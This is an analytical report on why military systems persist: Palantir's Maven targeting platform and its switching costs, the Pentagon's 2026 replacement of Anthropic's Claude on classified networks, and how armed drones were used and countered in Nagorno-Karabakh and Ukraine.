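| September 2026 | more than 100,000 | Harper |

The counts may not all measure the same thing. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven already had "tens of thousands" of users, which does not fit the first row unless he was counting differently. A count of accounts would also include people who don't use Maven every week.

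The number of Maven users doubled about every six months between May 2025 and January 2026, and about every eight months after that. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran, which began after the January count, but on these rough figures the war did not speed up Maven's spread.

### From a sensor feed to a strike

Maven's main screen is a map that shows information from drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and records of friendly forces. Computer-vision models search the incoming images and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike areas.

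A user checks the label and, if it looks right, turns the detection into a target with a few clicks. The software then suggests a ranking of the aircraft, missiles or guns that could reach the target, based on constraints such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, sends the request up the chain of command for approval, and later uses the same sensors to judge the damage. Before Maven, staff copied this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

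Maven later gained large language models, which let an analyst question the system in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. These functions have run on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove in 2026.

In the published workflow, people therefore confirm what an object is, choose whether and how to attack it, and approve the attack. Palantir also says its software makes no lethal decisions, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax carried. But the software influences all of these decisions because it selects what people look at and which weapon appears at the top of the list. Some human checks at earlier stages are also disappearing. In March 2026 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which was then responsible for much of Maven, said that by June the system would start sending commanders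 intelligence reports produced entirely by machines. People will still decide where to fire, but they will use these reports to do so.

### Seven sources of persistence

A rival to Maven would have to overcome seven kinds of attachment, and they are not equally strong.

The first is the data connections. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Many sensors use their own data formats, so someone has to build and maintain each link, and a rival would have to repeat that work before it could show a commander the same map. Government ownership might reduce this work. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that calls the platform government-owned and says the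 Defense Department owns the data and interfaces. Yet the Pentagon pays for licences, and Stanley has called Maven Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The government probably owns the data and the connections but not the Palantir software they plug into, and a new supplier would still have to make them work with its own software.

Stanley's office, the CDAO, has set up a way for other vendors to put their applications on Maven's data environment. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir for any single application and also makes the platform more attractive to the next developer, which is how increasing returns work in Arthur's model. At least one other Pentagon programme has chosen Maven as its operating platform and will use Palantir's data standards, according to Longport's notes on an investor call, *PLTR(Minutes): US Corporate Revenue Seen Holding Its Q2 Torrid Pace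 Through End-2027*.

Security accreditation, the formal permission to run software on a protected network, slows down newcomers more directly. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, has said that AI models take a lot of work to integrate into classified systems, according to CSIS. Maven already runs on the unclassified, secret and top secret networks, while a competitor with a better product would still have to wait for permission to install it there. But the Pentagon sets these rules, and it could lower the barrier by approving a second platform in advance.

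Training seems to tie users to Maven much less than it tied typists to their keyboards. The Army plans a standardised eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*. If a replacement needed a course of the same length, retraining 100,000 people would take 800,000 working hours in total, but only one day for each person, far less than typists in the 1890s needed to learn a new keyboard.

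The procedures that units build around Maven are harder to move. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August 2026 training summit. Palantir says more than 25,000 people, including contractors, now build things on the platform. During the Iran war, specialists at Transportation Command wrote about 33 small applications inside Maven in two weeks, including one that summarized the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays an interview with the official in charge, adds that about half are still in use.

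Leaving Maven would mean rebuilding all of this, though perhaps not at great expense. Transportation Command asked its specialists for a working first version within 24 hours. If a small team can write an application in a day, another team can probably rewrite it for a different platform almost as quickly, provided that someone still knows what it was for and the new platform has the same data.

In September 2026 Stanley said that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). If the Pentagon has shut those systems down, it has lost its fallback, and returning to them would get harder each year as staff who knew them leave. But his figure is imprecise, and he is the official who runs the programme. His demonstration six months earlier suggests that commanders may simply look at one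 screen instead of eight or nine, while some of the older systems keep running in the background.

Allies make it harder for the Pentagon to replace Maven, and the Pentagon only partly controls how much harder. NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, two years before the alliance bought its own version. Maven can restrict what each user sees by role and clearance, so American officers can share one picture with foreign officers without giving them all the data behind it. If the Pentagon changed platforms now, it would either break that link or require NATO to change too. Railways face a similar problem with gauge, since a line gains most from matching its neighbours. However, software is easier to convert than track, and two different platforms can exchange data if their owners agree on a format.

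Finally, guaranteed funding would tie the Pentagon more closely to Maven, but the Pentagon has promised it without clearly delivering it. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the status "as permanent a position as a program can get" in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Feinberg also moved responsibility for the system from NGA to the CDAO and made the Army responsible for future contracts.

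Public reporting does not confirm that the new status took effect. In August, a Pentagon official said that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as an instruction. When Vincent reported wider Marine access in October, the Pentagon did not immediately answer her questions about the contract. NGA's part of Maven has been a program of record since 2023, so some headlines about Maven's status refer to that part instead.

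The funding also depends on Congress. The Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. After the November elections, the government was still running on a stopgap funding bill that expires on 11 December, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Even if Maven receives the status, that cannot explain its spread, because most of the growth came before the memo.

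### Twenty people and two thousand

If Maven is much better than what came before, its survival needs no further explanation. The best-known evidence that it is better comes from Probasco's 2024 study. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

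For the study, Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees are anonymous, and many had built the system or argued for it. The team set out to explain how Maven came about, and left out operational details because the system is still in service. The study includes no experiments or test results and does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct.

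The two cells also worked under very different conditions, since the Iraq cell was fighting a war and the corps was firing at practice targets in an exercise. Networks and satellites improved greatly in the twenty years between them, so some of the saving would have come without Maven. It is unclear whether the figure of 20 includes the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers, or the people elsewhere who labelled images and kept the software running. A better test would give two similar teams the same scenario, one with Maven and the other with the tools it replaced.

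Still, the claimed saving is so large that it would matter even if it were heavily overstated. If Maven needed 200 people instead of 20, it would still do the job with a tenth of the staff. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that there was an improvement but weak evidence of its size, especially since soldiers were sceptical at first and changed their minds after using the system. They also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had fallen, so they were not accepting the software's output uncritically.

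A faster system can also leave people little time for each decision. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in the cell shared these decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Why Palantir's system won

Google's failure to win despite being Maven's first major partner is weaker evidence against path dependence than it seems. Google left before Maven had many users, connections or applications, and it left because of its own employees, not because a competitor beat it. In Arthur's terms, its lead was far too small to settle the outcome. The programme continued with the same leader and the same Pentagon sponsors, so the part that survived from 2017 was an organisation and a budget.

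Performance is the better explanation of Palantir's success from 2018 to about 2024. Its software competed with other companies' work in front of soldiers, under contracts that made suppliers easy to drop. Maven ran mostly on temporary research money, and the version the corps used had no guaranteed future. Almost none of the seven attachments was strong yet.

But that competition favoured firms with money. Probasco found that companies sometimes worked before a contract was final, paid for improvements themselves or accepted a loss, which many start-ups could not afford. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better technology to accept such losses, but a better-funded company can also win customers this way without having a better product. Nobody outside the programme can say which happened here, because the results of the head-to-head trials are not public.

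Political backing is a better explanation for Maven's later growth than for its early growth. Burger warns that people should look closely at the ties between technology executives and the Trump administration, and notes that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is very close to the vice president. Such ties cannot explain much of Maven's early growth, because the system matured and won its $480 million contract under President Biden. The increase to $1.3 billion and the program-of-record memo both came under President Trump. The journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed Maven's insiders and opponents for a book, told DefenseScoop that such developments were already happening but that the second Trump administration wants to go much faster.

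Lock-in is more a forecast about Maven than an explanation of its record so far. It would be evident if the Pentagon kept Maven after a better or cheaper rival became available, or if Palantir raised its prices and nobody left. Neither has clearly happened. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it", but its growth and popularity don't show whether users could leave. The data connections and security approvals do make switching harder, increasingly so as more units join. Maven was probably a good product that won a fairly open contest, and it now has protection from rivals that would remain even if its quality declined.

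Use also improves Maven to some extent, as the deployment flywheel requires. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers told the developers, who improved it, and engineers who accompanied units abroad said that this contact helped them make better changes. Such feedback from people mostly improves the software and the procedures. Learning from the data itself is limited by secure computing capacity, which Mazol said is one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges because the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Maven can therefore collect far more data than the Pentagon can learn from. Sytsma's model would treat this limit as a hardware shortage.

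Other countries may still be able to build something similar. Tom's Hardware reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Probasco works, reviewed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found that China is buying AI systems to support command decisions. Maven's existing connections make it hard for an American competitor to replace Palantir, but they don't stop a Chinese supplier that never had to connect to American networks.

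### The argument over a single vendor

The Pentagon argues that it needs a standard platform because its older systems worked together badly. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. With a single platform, the services and commands can see the same map, and users in one place can use a tool built in another. Feinberg adds in his memo that the new status would bring stable funding, rigorous testing and clear responsibility for results. Probasco sees a bureaucratic benefit too, because the armed services tend to organise training and maintenance only once they know a programme is permanent.

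Palantir replies to worries about dependence by saying Maven is open to other suppliers. When Palantir won the 2024 contract, it promised to connect any new sensor or AI tool the government wanted. It also says its software can work with many language models.

These assurances concern what runs on the platform, but critics are more worried about the platform itself. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the important question is whether Palantir's product becomes the one command system that everything else runs on. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The official also thought that the new status could turn Maven from a system that shows commanders information into one they use to direct attacks. If that happened, the Pentagon would depend on Palantir for a much more sensitive function than the one it first chose the company to perform.

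Another former official, in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), suspected that the hurried changeover had left security flaws. The promise of rigorous testing is also hard to reconcile with staff cuts at the Pentagon's independent testing office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved, according to a Brennan Center report cited by Tom's Hardware. Probasco, who admires Maven, thinks it grew so fast because it had little formal structure. She worries that the rules that come with a permanent programme could end the experimentation that made it good, in which case the Pentagon would be protecting the system just as it stopped improving.

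It would be sensible for the Pentagon to keep a second supplier able to run at least part of Maven's work on the same government-owned data, and to test the switch before anyone needs it. This would cost money and be less convenient than a single platform. The Pentagon has already drawn a similar conclusion about the language models inside Maven, for which it had relied on one company. Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model.

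## Removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified networks

Maven's language functions ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude within six months, and on 5 October the Pentagon said that it had stopped. A forced switch is useful evidence because users who would lose a lot by leaving ordinarily stay, so nobody finds out how much they would have lost. The order came the day before the war with Iran began, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while depending on it.

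### How Claude got there first

According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a research briefing for Congress, Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose kind, on classified US government networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says the Pentagon cleared it in late 2024. Palantir hosted the model inside the secure networks, so Anthropic did not have to build its own access.

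The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size.

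In February 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok still ran only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Claude had been alone on the classified networks for 14 to 20 months, depending on which starting date is right. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

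### The dispute and the court cases

Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

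The Pentagon argued that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts lawful uses of a critical tool. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, said that at a December meeting Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception. Anthropic replied that its limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

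Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. That day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which moved the effective deadline from 27 August to 1 September.

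Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders and one designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April, and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The appeals court also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

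On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

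None of these rulings required the Pentagon to keep Claude. Lin's injunction allowed it to change suppliers, and the other designation stayed in force throughout.

### Seven months and a week

Before the order, people familiar with the dispute estimated that the military would need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, expected to need more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That same month, Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, in a report carried by Air Force Times as *Hegseth wants Pentagon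 to dump Claude* (2026).

Evidence of the outcome comes mainly from two reports. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers Michael's remarks to journalists on 10 September. The other is a BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Who | Forecast or claim |
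|---|---|---|---|
| February | Before it | People familiar with the dispute | Three months or longer |
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth | Six months |
| 17 March | 18 | Stanley | More than a month to start |
| 19 March | 20 | Saunders | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael | About 90% moved, and the Maven work "months ago" |
| Late September | About 215 | BBC's sources | Claude still in use |
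| 5 October | 220 | Pentagon | Use "has ceased" |

The removal therefore took well under a year, but more than twice as long as the lowest estimate and 39 days longer than Hegseth had allowed. The BBC could not find out why the Pentagon missed its deadline.

Michael's account and the BBC's are hard to reconcile. He said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved months before 10 September. Several people told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before its October statement, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. They said that Claude was embedded in Maven and that analysts used it there, though the BBC did not date all of these uses to that week. Palantir may have moved Maven's standard functions early while some units kept running their own tools on Claude, or one side may be wrong, and the public evidence doesn't settle which.

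It is also unclear how complete the removal is. MeriTalk and the BBC received the same statement, that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another site's article, a television interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer is narrower than the statement and could leave room for some administrative or research use, but it may just be loose phrasing.

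### Where the time went

Replacing the model was the quick part of removing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", which the magazine said would take minutes. According to evidence in the California court's order, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so each upgrade is a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before they approve it. The classified networks therefore already had a routine for replacing one model with another, although every earlier replacement had also come from Anthropic.

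A new supplier's model needs its own security accreditation, and the pessimistic forecasts mostly concerned this step. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Accreditation seems to have gone faster than usual this time. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the order, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. The models still needed permission to operate after these agreements, and the dates of the permissions aren't public. But if Michael is right about Maven, at least one replacement was running on it within about five months, while Anthropic's vetting had taken 18 months.

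Replacing the software and workflows that people had built around Claude took more work. Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Operators had to reconfigure the data they fed into it. Developers had also made agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to search large amounts of data, and they stood to lose them.

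Civilian agencies are a rough comparison because they received the same order on the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Switching a tool off is easier than replacing it, and those agencies weren't about to fight a war. Still, the gap between a week and seven months suggests that how deeply Claude was integrated mattered far more than the model itself.

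Retraining users is harder to see in a timetable. They learn through trial and error which of a model's answers need checking, and a new model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, expected a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. Expert users, who had built the most elaborate workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best, would be the most exposed. When the model helps identify military targets, an unfamiliar error could have much worse consequences than the hours lost to training.

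Some work was also lost or done more slowly in the meantime. An official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were doing it by hand in programs such as Excel. Programmers lost access to Claude Code, which had been widely used in the Pentagon. These anecdotes aren't enough to estimate how much work was lost or delayed overall.

Part of the delay was deliberate. Some Pentagon staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, hoping for a settlement. That hope was reasonable, since on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here". Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another supplier or remove Claude in a way that allowed them to restore it quickly.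 The 220 days therefore include some waiting and bargaining, and a switch that everyone believed to be final might have been faster. But fear also sped up the removal. One official said that people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

### What users said about the replacements

Most opinions reported in the press in March favoured Claude. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The contractor added that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the change because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. A senior official was less sympathetic, saying that developers should not rely on a single tool.

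By September Michael was reporting the opposite. He told journalists that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had run the dispute with Anthropic and had a strong reason to present the change as a success. But the March complaints concerned older models, and models can improve a lot in six months, so both descriptions may have been fair at the time. The BBC's sources also said that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months. None of these accounts is based on a published test comparing the models on the same military task.

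Officials who used GenAI.mil also disagreed. One told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes work that would take four hours on government systems. That official blamed the platform, which offered no way to connect other software, build agents or use the AI inside an email inbox. Restoring Claude would not remove those limits. Access may also vary between units, because in July the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

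### How much the early lead was worth

Anthropic's early lead delayed its replacement by months but did not prevent it, even in wartime. How far this applies elsewhere depends on two unusual conditions.

The Pentagon could order its staff to comply, decide how quickly to accredit the replacements, and ask contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Many users would clearly have stayed with Claude, but their leaders made them switch. A private company facing a year of certification and a reluctant workforce might have kept Claude and accepted the terms. The case therefore shows that the Pentagon could bear the burden of switching, but it does not show that the burden was small.

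The other condition is that rivals had models of similar quality. They lacked classified access and some adaptation to government work, but apparently gained enough of both within months. The government behaved differently where Anthropic had something its rivals could not match. In April, the designation under the second law was still in force, but news reports cited by the California court said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model for cyber security. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker.

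The switch also provides little evidence about whether a better product could have displaced Claude in ordinary competition, because Anthropic lost its place over contract terms. Claude's monopoly was probably ending anyway, since the Pentagon was negotiating to bring other companies onto the classified networks before the order. Without the dispute, Claude would presumably have remained as one of several models.

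The order also left Maven's platform in place. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software, but it kept its contracts, data connections and users. As with David's typewriters, one layer changed while another stayed the same. No one has ordered Palantir's removal, which would be a much harder test of Maven's switching costs.

### Several models at once

The Pentagon now wants several models available for the same work. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading model changes every month and the military could have been stuck with one that fell behind. He already held this view in March, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying of the AI companies, "I want all of them."

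Having several approved models should make the next switch cheaper and easier, because the Pentagon has already paid for accreditation and at least some staff know how each model tends to fail. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) gives a small example from industry: Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on a single model supplier for any part of its work. Keeping several models also duplicates work, since someone has to test every new version of each one and check that important workflows still run on more than one model. If units skip that check and build everything around their favourite, they will still depend on one supplier even though the Pentagon has approved several.

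The policy also gives the Pentagon more bargaining power, because a threat to drop one supplier is more credible when others are already in use. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so a company that refuses the clause is excluded however good its model is. The same dispute over limits could still arise with another supplier. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it later had to amend its agreement. Losing OpenAI would probably disrupt the Pentagon less than losing Anthropic did, because other models are already approved. Maven users would still have access to the remaining models through Palantir's software.

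## Armed drones from Nagorno-Karabakh to Ukraine

The Pentagon could decide how quickly to replace Claude, but in a war the opponent also affects how long a system stays useful. In 2020 Azerbaijan used armed drones to help defeat Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other countries recognise as part of Azerbaijan but that Armenians had controlled since the early 1990s. Many observers expected the war to change how armies fight. A German defence institute concluded that Germany's own forces would hardly have stood a chance against an opponent with such drones, as Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*.

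Azerbaijan's best-known weapon was the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone made by the Turkish company Baykar. It can fly for 27 hours and drops small guided bombs. Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

A crew on the ground flies the TB2 over a radio link and decides when to fire, so its record is evidence about new unmanned weapons and only indirectly about AI. Armies would have the same reasons to copy or counter a weapon that used AI, though they might do so faster or slower.

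### What Armenia and Azerbaijan lost

The most detailed public record comes from Oryx (2020), a Dutch open-source intelligence website. Its contributors counted a loss only if they had a photograph or video of it. They counted 1,676 Armenian items, from tanks to trucks, and 243 Azerbaijani ones, a ratio of about seven to one. For many of the Armenian items, Oryx also identified the weapon responsible. Those entries add up to the following figures.

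| Armenian equipment | Destroyed | By TB2 alone | By loitering munition | By Spike anti-tank missile | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 146 | 83 | 13 | 23 | 27 |
| Rocket launchers | 75 | 61 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Anti-aircraft missile systems | 34 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 4 |

TB2s also accounted for about 130 of the roughly 140 towed guns that Oryx listed as destroyed. Oryx found evidence of only two lost TB2s.

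These figures probably overstate how effective the drones were. The Dupuy Institute's *Losses in latest Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (2020) advised considerable caution, because the people counting losses were far from the fighting and relied on drone footage. A TB2 films what it hits, and Azerbaijan's defence ministry published the videos, whereas artillery shells film nothing. Armenia had few drones to record Azerbaijani losses. Azerbaijan also captured 796 of the 1,676 Armenian items, which required ground troops, although drone strikes may have caused some Armenian units to abandon their equipment.

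The human losses were much more even. *The casualties of war*, a study of death records, estimates that among people aged 15 to 49 the war led to about 3,400 excess deaths in Azerbaijan, 2,800 in Armenia and 310 in Nagorno-Karabakh. Excess deaths are those above the number predicted from the 2015 to 2019 trend, and the pandemic complicates that comparison for 2020. Still, the estimate is evidence against the idea that drones let Azerbaijan win from a safe distance.

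### Why the drones got through

Other armies had already shot down some of the same types of drone in Libya and Syria, so the TB2 alone cannot explain Azerbaijan's success. To stop a drone, a defender must detect it, tell it apart from false echoes, pass its position to a launcher that can reach it, and fire before the enemy finds the launcher. According to Calcara and colleagues, Armenia had trouble at every stage.

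Most of Armenia's air-defense missile systems were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some of their radars could not track small targets. The systems were also poorly linked. Crews with short-range missiles sometimes detected a TB2 flying too high for them to hit but had no good way to hand the target to another battery. Armenia also had little equipment for jamming the drones' radio links.

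A radar reveals its position when it transmits, and Azerbaijan exploited this. Before the war it had converted about sixty An-2s, old Soviet light aircraft, to fly by remote control, and it sent some of them over Armenian lines as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track them, Azerbaijan attacked the radars with loitering munitions and missiles that home on radar signals. It jammed others with Turkish equipment. The TB2s could then attack guns, tanks and trucks with little risk.

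Nagorno-Karabakh is mountainous, which helped the attacker because mountains block radar beams and create false echoes. The Armenians also made themselves easy to see by putting air-defence systems in exposed, fixed positions close to the front and by moving large groups of troops across open ground in daylight without air defence. They were still moving troops this way several days into the war.

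Azerbaijan used the drones alongside artillery, crewed aircraft and special forces, who marked hidden targets with lasers. Its defence budget in 2020 was more than three times Armenia's, and Turkey supplied equipment, trained personnel and, by some accounts, the commanders who ran the drone campaign. In the war's most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the town of Shusha. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian armour there, so the soldiers fought in the streets with rocket-propelled grenades and other portable weapons, supported by artillery. Armenia surrendered once the town fell.

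Late in the war, Armenia brought in newer Buk and Tor missile systems and Russian jamming equipment, and Russian forces also jammed drones from a base in Armenia. These measures made Azerbaijan's drones less effective before the war ended, but they came too late and in numbers too small to change the result.

Earlier in 2020, Syrian forces had used an even simpler defence. Turkey had been locating Syrian soldiers through their mobile phones and attacking them with TB2s and artillery. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper instead, Turkey quickly lost much of its advantage.

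### The TB2 in Ukraine

Ukraine had used at least a dozen TB2s for reconnaissance before it first attacked with one in October 2021. The strike hit a howitzer in the Donbas region despite Russian air-defence and jamming equipment in the area, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Is Ukraine Using Drones Against Russia*.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, TB2s attacked the long columns of vehicles heading for Kyiv. TWZ's *Ukraine's TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again* (2025) calls these attacks pivotal and says the drones later helped Ukraine retake Snake Island in the Black Sea. The documented hits are more modest. By October 2023, Oryx had recorded TB2 hits on targets including five tanks, six towed guns, six naval vessels and over a dozen anti-aircraft missile systems, according to Defense News' *Are the once vaunted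 Bayraktar drones losing their shine in Ukraine* (2023). In Nagorno-Karabakh, TB2s had destroyed 83 tanks in 44 days.

Small drones also contributed to the early defence of Ukraine. CNA's *Russian Military Autonomy in Ukraine Four Months In* (2022) reports that the Mavic, a commercially available Chinese drone, played a large part in finding targets for artillery. Ukrainian volunteers used drones with heat-sensing cameras to drop bombs of about 1.5 kilograms on Russian columns near Kyiv, according to Azattyk's *Украинанын таамай тийген дрондору, согуштун жаңы тактикасы*.

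Ukraine said it received 50 more TB2s after the invasion began, but the aircraft had largely disappeared from the battlefield by the end of 2022, according to Business Insider. The TB2 therefore served as a regular strike weapon in the full-scale war for about ten months at most. In October 2023, Colonel Volodymyr Valiukh of Ukrainian military intelligence stopped short of calling the TB2 useless but said Ukraine now had few opportunities to use it. The last TB2 flight he had observed lasted 30 minutes.

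It is less clear how many TB2s survived. In *Bayraktar TB2 drones were hailed as Ukraine's savior*, Shoaib (2023) reports that the drone analyst Samuel Bendett thought Russia had shot down almost all of them. Can Kasapoglu, another analyst, told Breaking Defense (2023) that Ukraine seemed to be keeping them in reserve for favourable conditions. Baykar's chief executive said they still flew daily to track targets, and company logs seen by Defense News supported this. Baykar has an interest in defending its product, but its claim is compatible with Valiukh's account, since both describe an aircraft that had mostly stopped attacking.

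### How each side adapted

The TB2 is slow and fairly large, and it depends on radio signals. Russia could therefore counter it without inventing anything. It arranged short-range Pantsir and Tor missiles and longer-range Buks in overlapping layers and improved its jamming. Armenia had used two of these systems against the same drone in 2020, but Russia had far more of them. This may be why Russia adapted in months rather than the years it would have taken to develop a new missile.

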